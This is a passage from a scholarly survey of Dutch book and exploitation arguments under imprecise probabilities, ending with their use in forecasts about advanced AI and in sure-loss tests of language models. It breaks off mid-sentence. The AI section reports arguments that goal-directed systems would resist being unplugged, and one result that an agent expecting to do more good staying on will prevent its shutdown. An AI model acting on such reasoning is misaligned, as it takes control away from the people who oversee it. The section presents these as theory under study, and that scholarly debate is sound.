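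Chandler proves that maximin never permits refusing both bets, whatever the agent's range of probabilities, if the agent is certain that it will choose rationally at the second offer, knows its own beliefs and will remember its first choice. Under the same assumptions, more permissive rules still allow the agent to refuse both. One such rule allows any option that is best under at least one of the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent has two probabilities, one certain of H and the other certain that H is false, and thinks that it is equally likely to accept or refuse B whether or not it accepts A. Under the first probability, refusing A has an expected payoff of 7.5 and accepting it has −2.5, so the agent may refuse A. Under the second, B is certain to lose 10, so the agent may refuse B as well.

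Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to Mahtani's later survey, they think a rational agent may refuse both bets in a case like Elga's. Sarah Moss allows this in at least some cases. On her account, the agent may act on one of its probabilities when it refuses A, then change its mind and act on another when it refuses B. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the intuitive answer for Elga's bets, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that imprecise agents find harder to avoid.

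Mahtani objects that an agent can look ahead in this way only if it can predict its own choices. In her view, people with imprecise probabilities usually can't. Someone unsure whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might pay 45 cents for a $1 bet on rain, but could just as easily have refused. The choice is as arbitrary as a guess about whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. For an agent that has refused A, taking B means paying 10 to get back 25 if H is true, which is equivalent to paying 0.40 for a bet that pays 1. Since 0.40 is between 0.1 and 0.8, the agent cannot tell in advance whether it will accept.

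This is a good objection to the claim that ordinary people with imprecise opinions already choose by maximin. It is less convincing for an agent that follows a fixed rule, such as a firm with a written trading policy, because that agent can predict its own decisions. But coherence alone does not provide such a rule, since a coherent agent may either trade or abstain at any price between its buying and selling prices. Only an agent that has also adopted a fixed rule can look ahead as Seidenfeld, Sahlin and Weirich suggest.

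### Planning the whole sequence

An agent can also compare complete plans before the first offer and then carry one out. Elga's bets allow four plans.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff for p from 0.1 to 0.8 | Values of p for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | −5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
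| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | None |

If the agent adopts any plan that is best under some probability in its range, it never refuses both bets. It can still refuse either bet when that bet is offered alone.

Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. In one situation, Sally has refused A and is then offered B. In another, B is the only bet she is offered. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga thinks that if refusing it is rationally permissible in one, it is also permissible in the other. He considers a basic rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

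Defenders of "resolute choice" reply that people who keep to their plans do better at satisfying their own desires. Mahtani adds that planning can still work despite her objection about unpredictable betting, because even if the agent's choice of plan depends on a whim, the plan then settles its later choices. Elliott Thornley has proposed a related policy for agents with incomplete preferences, of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

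Elga questions whether Sally has a reason to follow her plan when the second offer arrives. His objection does not suggest that an agent that follows its plans will lose money or miss a certain gain, which is what matters for an exploitation argument.

Planning helps the incoherent agent just as much. Suppose the agent uses its stated prices to form a plan, but switches to another available plan if that one pays more in every outcome. The bets it buys then depend on which bets are on offer.

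| Bets on offer | What the agent buys | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, at 0.30 each | Both, for 0.60 | No |
| "a or b", at 0.55 | Nothing | No |
| All three | "a or b", for 0.55 | No |

When all three bets are on offer, the agent's choice is consistent with coherent prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, although its stated prices are still incoherent. It could also keep to its limit of 0.50 for "a or b" by buying only the bet on a. That choice is best if a, b and c have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so an observer who saw only this choice would find no fault with it.

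The incoherence appears only when we compare the first two rows. No single probability function explains both choices, because buying a and b for 0.30 each requires "a or b" to have a probability of at least 0.60, and declining "a or b" at 0.55 requires it to be at most 0.55. However, no single probability explains the choices of Elga's imprecise agent either, if it refuses A and B when each is offered alone. Refusing A requires p to be at least 0.6, and refusing B requires it to be at most 0.4.

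A range of probabilities can explain why Elga's agent refuses A and B, since A is a bad bet at one end of the range and B is at the other. It cannot explain the refusal in the running example, because 0.55 is a bargain under every probability function compatible with the agent's prices for a and b.

The test for dominated choices gives the same result for both agents. Each can end up worse off in every outcome than it needed to be if both judge bets one at a time, but neither does if both compare whole plans. Counting missed gains as losses therefore does not separate incoherent agents from coherent ones, and a defender of coherence still needs Walley's argument about what an agent's commitments imply.

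### Guaranteed gains

Prices that make an agent vulnerable to a sure loss can also bring it a sure gain. Hájek made this point in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005) about agents that buy and sell at a single price. At the running example's prices, such an agent is sure to lose 0.10 to an opponent who makes the right trades, and sure to gain 0.10 from a careless trader who makes the opposite ones. Reversing every trade in a Dutch book against two-sided prices always turns the sure loss into an equal sure gain. One might ask why the possible gain does not count in the prices' favour if the possible loss counts against them.

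Hájek's solution is to consider every bet that the agent regards as fair or favourable, not just the fair ones. An agent whose prices are probabilities can then make sure gains too, for instance by buying a guaranteed 1 for 0.90, while still accepting no sure loss. Prices that break the rules of probability therefore have no special advantage in making sure gains.

With one-sided prices, even a coherent agent can make a sure gain by trading at its own prices. If it will pay up to 0.30 for each of the bets on a, b and c, and someone sells it all three at that price, it pays 0.90 and gets back 1. Elga's pair of bets also gives the agent a sure gain if it accepts both. Whoever offers the pair loses 5 in that case and nothing if the agent refuses both, so an opponent looking for a guaranteed profit has no reason to offer it.

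## When prices change with new evidence

In the examples so far, the agent has learned nothing between trades. If it does learn something, an opponent can trade with it before and after the evidence arrives. The agent's prices can still be incoherent without exposing it to a sure loss, but the ban on sure loss now rules out some established methods of learning from evidence, in addition to a few careless prices.

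### Prices for bets that can lapse

Suppose an agent buys a bet f for μ on the condition that event E occurs. It gains f − μ if E occurs, and otherwise the bet is called off and its money is refunded. The agent's conditional buying price for f given E is the highest μ such that it will buy on these terms at any lower price.

Suppose the agent in the running example raises its price for "a or b" to 0.60, which makes its prices coherent. Someone then offers it a bet on a that lapses if c occurs.

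| | a occurs | b occurs | c occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet on a, bought for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Bet on a that lapses if c occurs, bought for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |

The bet that can lapse does at least as well in every outcome, so the agent should be willing to pay at least 0.30 for it too. If the agent will pay no more than 0.20, its prices are incoherent, but nobody can make a certain profit from them. If it will pay 0.80, an opponent can sell it this bet at that price and an ordinary bet on b for 0.30. The agent then loses 0.10 if a or b occurs and 0.30 if c occurs.

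The generalised Bayes rule gives the coherent price. It updates each probability function compatible with the agent's other prices in the usual way, by dividing the probability of a by the probability of "a or b". The compatible functions assign at least 0.30 to each of a and b. The result is lowest, at 0.30, when a has probability 0.30 and b has 0.70, and highest, at 0.70, when these are swapped. The conditional buying price is therefore 0.30 and the selling price is 0.70. Miranda explains that coherence permits no other conditional price if the agent has priced every gamble and the condition has a lower probability above zero.

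The agent agrees to these terms before it learns anything, and it might want different terms afterwards. Walley's updating principle assumes that it won't: the agent will accept a gamble after learning E exactly when it now accepts the same gamble on the condition that it is called off unless E occurs. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, see no compelling reason for this, because people reconsider old evidence and learn things they could not have listed in advance. They start from a weaker principle, that someone who is sure they will later prefer one gamble to another should not strictly prefer the other now. Even this principle has exceptions, such as a person who expects to forget something important.

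A Dutch book that extends over time depends on some link of this kind. An opponent who can't predict anything about the agent's later prices can't plan trades that are certain to make a profit. The results below therefore concern agents that revise their prices by a known rule.

### Dilation

Dilation occurs when the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices widens no matter what the agent learns. In an example from Miranda, someone draws a hidden ball from an urn that holds one green ball and one red ball. They then draw a visible ball from one of two other urns, the left one if the hidden ball is green and the right one if it is red. Each of these two urns holds two green balls, one red ball and two balls of unknown colour.

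Before seeing the visible ball, the agent has a buying price and a selling price of 0.50 for a bet that the hidden ball is green. Afterwards, the probability that the hidden ball is green depends on how many green balls the left and right urns hold.

| Green balls in left urn | Green balls in right urn | Probability that the hidden ball is green, if the visible ball is green | The same, if the visible ball is red |
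|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The other combinations give probabilities between these extremes. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the agent's prices become 1/3 and 2/3 if the visible ball is green, and 1/4 and 3/4 if it is red.

In each row, the two updated probabilities average 1/2 when weighted by the chance of each colour. The prices spread out because the lowest probability after a green ball and the lowest after a red ball come from different rows, which cannot both describe the urns. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, find the same mismatch in another case of dilation and call it overfitting, because the rule uses a different worst case for each observation.

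Dilation does not produce a sure loss. If the left and right urns each hold three green balls, the probability stays at 1/2, which is compatible with all the agent's prices before and after the draw. An opponent who sold the agent the bet for 0.50 would have to pay more than 2/3 to buy it back after a green ball. Gong and Meng conclude that, for betting prices, dilation merely keeps the agent out of some bets. They find it more troubling when the interval is an estimate of an unknown true probability, because evidence should narrow an estimate.

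It can, however, lead the agent to miss a gain. Suppose that after the agent sees the visible ball, someone offers it a bet that the hidden ball is green and a bet that it is red, for 0.40 each. Buying both guarantees a gain of 0.20. The agent would have bought either bet before the draw, but its buying price for each is now at most 1/3, so it refuses both if it judges them separately. As with Elga's bets, it can avoid this by considering the two bets together.

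An agent may even pay to remain ignorant. Suppose it can buy the bet on green for 0.40, either before or after it sees the visible ball, and it refuses any bet whose lowest expected gain is negative. If it decides before it looks, it buys the bet, with an expected gain of 0.10. If it looks first, it refuses the bet whichever colour it sees. It might therefore pay 0.05 not to look, which leaves it 0.05 worse off in every outcome than if it had looked and bought the bet anyway. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, replies that this problem depends on the agent's decision rule, and that under some rules free information never makes it worse off in expectation.

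### Updating rules that lead to a sure loss

Gong and Meng compare the generalised Bayes rule with two alternatives, using a puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will go free, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die. The guard answers truthfully, but nobody knows how he chooses between B and C if A is the one going free.

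Before the guard answers, the fair price of a bet that A will go free is 1/3. If the guard would name B with probability δ when A is going free, then the probability that A goes free, given that the guard names B, is δ/(1 + δ). This rises from 0 to 1/2 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

Dempster's rule comes from the theory of belief functions. It gives the selling price as the highest probability that A goes free and the guard names B, divided by the highest probability that the guard names B. This is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The geometric rule divides the corresponding lowest probabilities to give the buying price, which is 0/(1/3) = 0. Under each rule, the other price comes from applying the same method to the opposite event. The results are the same if the guard names C.

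| Rule | Buying price after either answer | Selling price after either answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 | 1/2 | Dilation |
| Dempster's | 1/2 | 1/2 | Sure loss |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | Sure loss |

An agent that uses Dempster's rule will sell an opponent the bet for 0.34 before the guard answers and buy it back for 0.49 afterwards, losing 0.15 whoever goes free. An agent that uses the geometric rule will buy the bet for 0.33 and later sell it for 0.01, losing 0.32. Gong and Meng trace the fault in Dempster's rule to its implicit assumption that, if A is going free, the guard was certain to give whichever answer he gave. But he can't have been certain to name B and also certain to name C.

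The generalised Bayes rule never leads to a sure loss of this kind. Under any one probability function, the current probability of an event is a weighted average of its possible updated values, so those values cannot all be higher than the current one or all be lower. However, Gong and Meng prove that the rule's intervals are always at least as wide as those of the other two rules. If an agent starts in complete ignorance about an event, with prices of 0 and 1 for a bet on it, the generalised Bayes rule also leaves those prices unchanged after any evidence with a lower probability above zero, while Dempster's rule can narrow them.

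Gong and Meng write that users of imprecise probabilities must "accept intrinsic contradictions". Wheeler disagrees. He argues that if avoiding sure loss is a basic requirement, it rules out both Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, except in special cases where they are guaranteed not to cause a sure loss. This requirement is weaker than coherence, but it still gives us a reason to reject both rules in the prisoners' case, and we don't have to claim that the agent should have paid more for anything.

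One of the special cases shows what coherence adds to avoiding sure loss. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. The agent knows nothing about the fighters, so its prices for a bet on the boxer are 0 and 1. A witness then reports whether the results "match", meaning heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler. Under Dempster's rule, the agent prices the boxer at 1/2 after either report. This doesn't expose it to a sure loss, because 1/2 lies between its earlier prices.

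But if the agent also accepts these prices in advance, as conditional prices, it will pay almost 0.50 for a bet on the boxer that is called off unless the results match, and the same for one that is called off if they do match. Exactly one of these bets takes effect, so the pair is equivalent to an ordinary bet on the boxer, for which the agent's limit is 0. Its prices are therefore incoherent, although nobody can exploit them. Gong and Meng think 1/2 is still a sensible answer if the witness means that the coin somehow decides the fight. In that case the agent has learned something new about how the fight works, not just which of two possible results occurred.

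### Infinitely many possible observations

The boxer argument combines two bets that can lapse. Walley and Williams disagree about whether an agent must accept a combination of infinitely many such bets.

Suppose someone picks two natural numbers, m and n, and an agent's fair price for a bet that n is larger than m is 0.50. Suppose also that, given any value of m, the agent's price for a bet on any particular value of n is 0. Only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to m, so given any value of m, its price for the bet that n is larger than m is 1.

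An opponent can buy the ordinary bet from the agent for 0.51, then sell the agent infinitely many bets that n is larger than m, one for each possible value of m. Each of these bets costs 0.99 and is called off unless m has that value. Exactly one takes effect, and its payout cancels what the agent owes on the ordinary bet, so the agent loses 0.48 whatever n and m are.

Walley thinks that an agent that accepts each of these bets must accept them all together, so he rules out the agent's prices. Williams requires the agent to accept only finite combinations, and none of these guarantees a loss. Suppose the opponent sells the bets for the first million values of m. If m is larger than a million, all of these bets lapse, and the agent keeps 0.51 when n is no larger than m. Walley's extra requirement is called conglomerability. De Finetti discovered in 1930 that an unconditional price can lie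 outside the range of all the conditional ones, and he rejected conglomerability as a rule of rationality.

Miranda and Zaffalon explain in *Conglomerable coherence* that the two theories agree when there are finitely many outcomes. They also describe an argument for conglomerability based on the agent's later behaviour. If the agent will use its conditional prices once it learns m, the opponent no longer needs infinitely many bets and can buy the ordinary bet for 0.51, wait until the agent learns m, and sell the bet back for 0.99. The case for conglomerability is therefore strongest for an agent that commits now to its later prices. Miranda and Zaffalon also show that Walley's condition misses some consequences of conglomerability, though it misses none when every conditioning event has a lower probability above zero.

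### Forecasts that a model revises inconsistently

Dempster's rule produced a sure loss in the prisoners' case because every possible later price was higher than the current one. An agent that buys and sells at a single price can also face a sure loss when some of its possible later prices are higher and others lower. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such an agent can lose.

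Here, a predictive model is called coherent if its current forecast equals its expected later forecast. This is not Walley's condition. The expected later forecast is the average of the forecasts the model would make after seeing new data, weighted by the probability it gives each possible set of data. Let D be the total variation distance between the two forecasts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The largest guaranteed loss is then D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth.

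The result assumes that the agent buys or sells any contract at the contract's expected payoff under the model's forecast at the time. It also assumes that the agent's wealth must always cover the most it could owe on contracts it has sold, without counting possible payoffs from contracts it holds.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.60. It gives a new reading equal probabilities of being high or low, and would change its forecast to 0.65 after a high reading or 0.05 after a low one. Its expected later forecast is 0.35, so D is 0.25. An agent that trades on the model's forecasts starts with wealth of 1, and a bookmaker makes three trades with the agent.

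1. Before the reading, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays 0.80 if it rains, for 0.48.
2. At the same time, the bookmaker buys from the agent a contract that pays 0.80 times the later forecast, for 0.28. The agent now has 0.80.
3. After the reading, the agent owes 0.52 or 0.04 on the contract about its forecast. The bookmaker pays it the same amount for a new contract that pays 0.80 if it rains, so the agent still has 0.80.

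The two contracts on rain cancel, so the agent ends with 0.80 whatever happens, a loss of 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The bookmaker can't raise the stakes, because the agent has only 0.80 after the third trade and could owe all of it on the contract it has just sold.

No other set of trades guarantees a larger loss. Let L be a loss that the bookmaker can guarantee. The agent considers every trade fair at the time, so L can come only from the disagreement between the two forecasts. L is at most D times the range of the agent's net payoff from the outcome contracts it traded before the update. The wealth requirement limits that range to 1 − L, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D). Even when D is 1, the guaranteed loss is at most half the agent's wealth.

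The formula does not apply to an agent with separate buying and selling prices. In the urn example, an opponent who sold the agent a bet for 0.50 could not buy it back cheaply, because the agent's selling price had risen.

Reason and colleagues also tested how consistently various models revise their forecasts, using eight datasets. They detected no inconsistency in methods that apply Bayes's rule exactly, but found it in many others. One version or another of TabPFN, a model pretrained to predict from tables of data, was the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets. Yet on every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least about ten times as inconsistent, on their measure, as a generally less accurate approximation to Bayesian updating. In a separate experiment on choosing which data to collect, two selection criteria that give the same choice for consistent models gave different choices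 in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The loss when the choices differed depended on the model's accuracy and was not correlated with its inconsistency.

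## What exploitation arguments establish about advanced AI

Philosophers mostly use exploitation arguments to say how an agent should set its prices, but some writers on AI use them to forecast what machines will do. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will converge on maximising expected utility, a design from John von Neumann's work in economics. He thought such systems would share certain drives whatever their goals. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while unplugged. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a longer version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

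### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

Suppose a system will pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. It spends $150 and ends up where it started. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the strongest version of the argument, which assumes only that something responds to the wasted money, whether or not the system wants to be rational. The system may notice the waste and change its own habits, its programmers may change them, or a training process may reinforce behaviour that wastes less.

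If people can predict a mistake, a more capable system should be able to find and remove it easily. Arbital therefore concludes that we should not expect to predict any large, damaging departure from expected utility in advance. This is weaker than claiming that the system maximises expected utility exactly, which would take too much computation. A system with limited computation might, for example, give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem and a lemma together, because the lemma suggested a proof. The argument has acknowledged gaps. Harmless inconsistencies may not be worth removing, and a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware may never have faced pressure to remove its inconsistencies.

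To get from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, the argument needs several further premises.

| Claim about the system | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| It avoids sure loss | Something finds and removes every certain loss |
| Its prices are coherent | It accepts any combination of deals it accepts singly, and any deal better than one it accepts |
| Its prices fit one probability function | It buys and sells each bet at the same price |
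| Its preferences are complete | Given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Its choices fit expected utility | Its preferences also satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity |

The bottom two rows come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy all four axioms. Independence means an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, if the other 50% gives the same result either way. Continuity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when it is large enough.

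Yudkowsky's essay first uses offers of apples to argue for a single probability function. Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. It will swap one apple for 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, because it values that offer at 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 apples. If its weights add up to only 0.9, it will refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, which it values at 0.99. Yudkowsky then restates the argument as a Dutch book against a market-maker who buys and sells tickets at a single price. He concedes that newcomers would probably find this assumption questionable, and treats the market-maker as shorthand for an argument that needs only a preference for more apples over fewer.

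Refusing the 1.1 apples is a missed gain, so a ban on sure loss does not forbid it. Both apple calculations assume that the agent values an offer by multiplying each payoff by a fixed weight and adding the results. An agent with coherent buying prices of 0.45 for heads and 0.45 for tails doesn't do this. Its prices add up to 0.90, but it still accepts the 1.1 apples, because coherence requires it to value a guaranteed payoff in full. The essay relies on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that an agent must use such weights, but does not explain the theorem in detail.

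For independence, the essay adapts a puzzle by Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will receive nothing if a coin lands heads and $1 million if it lands tails. Before the flip, they pay a penny to replace the million with a 90% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to switch back. They end up one cent worse off if the coin lands heads and two cents worse off if it lands tails. Someone who could predict the second switch would not pay for the first, so this example, like Elga's pair of bets, depends on the agent's failure to look ahead.

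### Thornley's objection

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems cited for the forecast do not support it, because none shows that an agent risks a dominated strategy unless its choices fit expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms and does not mention dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

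Thornley calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He applies the term to Dutch books, money pumps such as the taxi rides, and other self-defeating behaviour. Grouping them suits his purpose, since he thinks avoiding these failures does not require maximising expected utility. But the term then covers both accepting losses and missing gains. The agent in the running example can make dominated choices, although nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Evidence that an AI system never accepts a Dutch book is therefore not evidence that it avoids dominated strategies in Thornley's sense.

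He also reads Dutch book arguments as constraining credences but not preferences. He is right that they don't require preferences to be complete. But a Dutch book consists of bets that an agent is willing to take, so the arguments directly constrain the agent's preferences between taking bets and leaving them. They constrain credences only through the rule that turns credences into choices, which is why Hedden's agent can break the laws of probability without accepting a Dutch book.

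Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still cannot choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such a person might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and later the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without ever acting against a preference.

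Agents with two prices can lose money in the same way. Wheeler's agent, which buys a bet at 0.30 and sells it at 0.70, is free to trade or abstain at any price in between. If it buys at 0.50 and later sells at 0.45, it loses 0.05 however the bet turns out. Its prices are coherent and did not require either trade.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person who gave up the egg and dollar would keep the album, and Wheeler's agent would refuse to sell at 0.45. The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent following the policy is immune to every money pump for completeness, but its choices need not fit expected utility theory.

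### Replies to Thornley

One commenter replied with a theorem about an agent that states how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no series of moves can return the agent to its starting point with less money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley answered that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The set-up also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because the agent names a price for every pair of situations.

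Another commenter compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that an agent with preferential gaps can have plenty of other preferences and be arbitrarily powerful. He also agreed that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He denied only that the threat of exploitation makes a powerful agent with incomplete preferences likely to become one later.

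John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for that change in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least and the other likes it most, so they never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If they agreed in advance to allow, with suitable probabilities, some swaps that one of them dislikes, they would get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

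This argument is about missed gains, since the pair lose nothing if they don't make the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the two people in their model oddly ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains. The agent looks ahead, considers the plans acceptable to it, and rules out any that is worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier. The proofs also cover choices under uncertainty.

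The agent might still gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. The article proves that if the agent doesn't know the structure of the choices ahead, this never happens while no new options appear. When new options do appear, the number of options the agent cannot compare limits how far this can go. If the agent does know what is coming, it picks a plan at the start. The article compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its first step was arbitrary. A critic replied that such an agent simply completes all its preferences at the start.

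The argument has another gap besides completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which a player can either refuse to play, for a result of 0, or name a whole number, for a result of −1 if it matches a hidden number and 1 otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number might be the hidden one. But under any probability function, some numbers are so unlikely to be hidden that naming one has a higher expected utility than refusing. No expected-utility description therefore fits the refusal, even though the three results are completely ranked. The game needs infinitely many numbers, and the article leaves open whether an undominated choice can also lack an expected-utility description in games of bounded length.

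More recent work is divided. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents theorems of this kind as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, though it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds that safe systems need incomplete preferences. Thornley's later work on whether AI systems would resist shutdown starts from explicit assumptions about preferences. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), these include transitivity, a weakened form of independence, and planning by working backwards from later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent its shutdown.

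### Continuity and the cost of immunity

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the same forecast in 2023 and rejected it on different grounds. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves. But he finds that nobody has given one for continuity.

Suppose a system prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a disaster, but will not trade the middling outcome for any gamble that risks disaster. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and also to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The system gets something it values for each penny, so it has not accepted a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales suggests that one could drop continuity, since weaker models of choice do without it, or keep it openly as a simplifying assumption. The "non-Archimedean"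 utilities in the 2025 paper's title violate continuity, because they can rank one aim so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first.

Bales also doubts that advanced systems will be immune to exploitation. A system gains nothing from being immune to trades that no one will offer. For the danger to be real, someone must know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the trades. Such a person may find it easier to lie, make threats or use better information, and consistent preferences do not protect against any of these.

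Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort needed to achieve it could instead go into improving other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. Exact maximisation takes too much computation if the system describes the world in fine detail. An AI system with circular preferences also may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will use resources to get A when the original would rather have C.

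Bales points out that some successful institutions are exploitable too. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Majority votes then favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, but companies still use majority voting. Omohundro expected AI systems to repair any weakness that had some chance of being exploited, because they could inspect and improve themselves. If repairs require a lot of resources, however, a small chance of exploitation may not justify them. Bales concludes that there will be pressure on AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

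He adds that predicting only that an agent will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may value having each item at the particular time it gets it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behaviour fits some utility function. Predicting behaviour therefore requires limiting what the utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, for example, johnswentworth (2024) considers only values that depend on the state of the world at a final time.

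### What an unexploitable system might still do

If an AI system avoids every sure loss, it follows only that some probability function is compatible with its prices. The system need not use that function to make decisions, and an observer who assumed it did could predict its choices wrongly. In the running example, a maximiser with the compatible probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would buy "a or b" at 0.55, but the agent refuses.

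Even a system that refuses every bet avoids sure loss, so we cannot infer from the absence of sure losses whether a system has a stable goal or would resist shutdown. Predicting either requires evidence about the system's preferences.

### What training and competition could select for

Training can select for more than avoiding sure loss, because a numerical reward reflects missed gains as well as losses. Suppose a system buys separate bets on a and b for a total of 0.60 when a single bet on "a or b" with the same payoff costs 0.55. It scores 0.05 less each time than a system that buys the single bet. Training discourages this mistake even though no opponent can exploit it.

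Training on reward may even favour single probabilities over coherent pairs of buying and selling prices. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and a system can repeatedly pay 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if it happens. A system that buys every time gains 0.10 per bet on average. One with a buying price of 0.30 and a selling price of 0.70 may refuse every time and gain nothing. Refusing is coherent, but training that rewards the average result will tend to remove this behaviour.

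This is a better reason than the threat of a Dutch book to expect advanced systems to resemble expected-utility maximisers. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that there is a force in this direction. AI Impacts notes that this force would not act on a system without preferences.

However, training corrects only mistakes that lower the system's reward. If nobody ever offers the bet on "a or b" during training, a limit of 0.50 doesn't lower the reward and may persist. For a one-off event, no frequency shows which single probability would do best. Systems can also perform well while remaining inconsistent, as TabPFN did in the tests by Reason and colleagues.

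Competition adds a different pressure, because rivals can take money directly from a trader that accepts sure losses. A trader whose buying prices are too low only loses business, but the rivals that win it may grow faster. *Agency and Coherence* suggests that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model step by step during training, pushes towards consistency more gently than an environment full of ruthless, consistent rivals would. How far a system moves beyond avoiding sure loss may therefore depend on whom it trades with after training.

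Developers can also impose stronger conditions, intentionally or not. The 2025 paper on incomplete preferences points out that people who supply preference data for training must usually pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. The data then look complete even if the people's preferences were incomplete.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using theorems about rational choice to evaluate models and guide their training. Separate tests check whether a model's probabilities satisfy de Finetti's condition, whether its purchases under different budgets fit some utility function, and whether its investments fit expected utility. Training on de Finetti's condition would remove caution as well as mistakes, because it would push a system towards a single price even if its separate buying and selling prices were coherent. To keep the caution, a developer could instead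 penalise violations of Walley's condition, which allows the two prices to differ.

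## Sure-loss tests on language models

Researchers can measure how far a language model is from avoiding sure loss. They ask it for the probabilities of several related events, treat the answers as prices, and calculate how much an opponent could be sure of winning by betting at those prices. The calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes, so it also works for events that haven't happened yet.

### Guaranteed profit per unit staked

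In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar apply this method to forecasts of stock returns. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that a model states for events E₁, …, Eₙ, and let Eᵢ(ω) be 1 if Eᵢ occurs in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The opponent chooses a stake bᵢ on each event. If bᵢ is positive, the opponent buys the bet from the model at pᵢ, and if it is negative, the opponent sells the bet to the model at the same price. The arbitrage profit is

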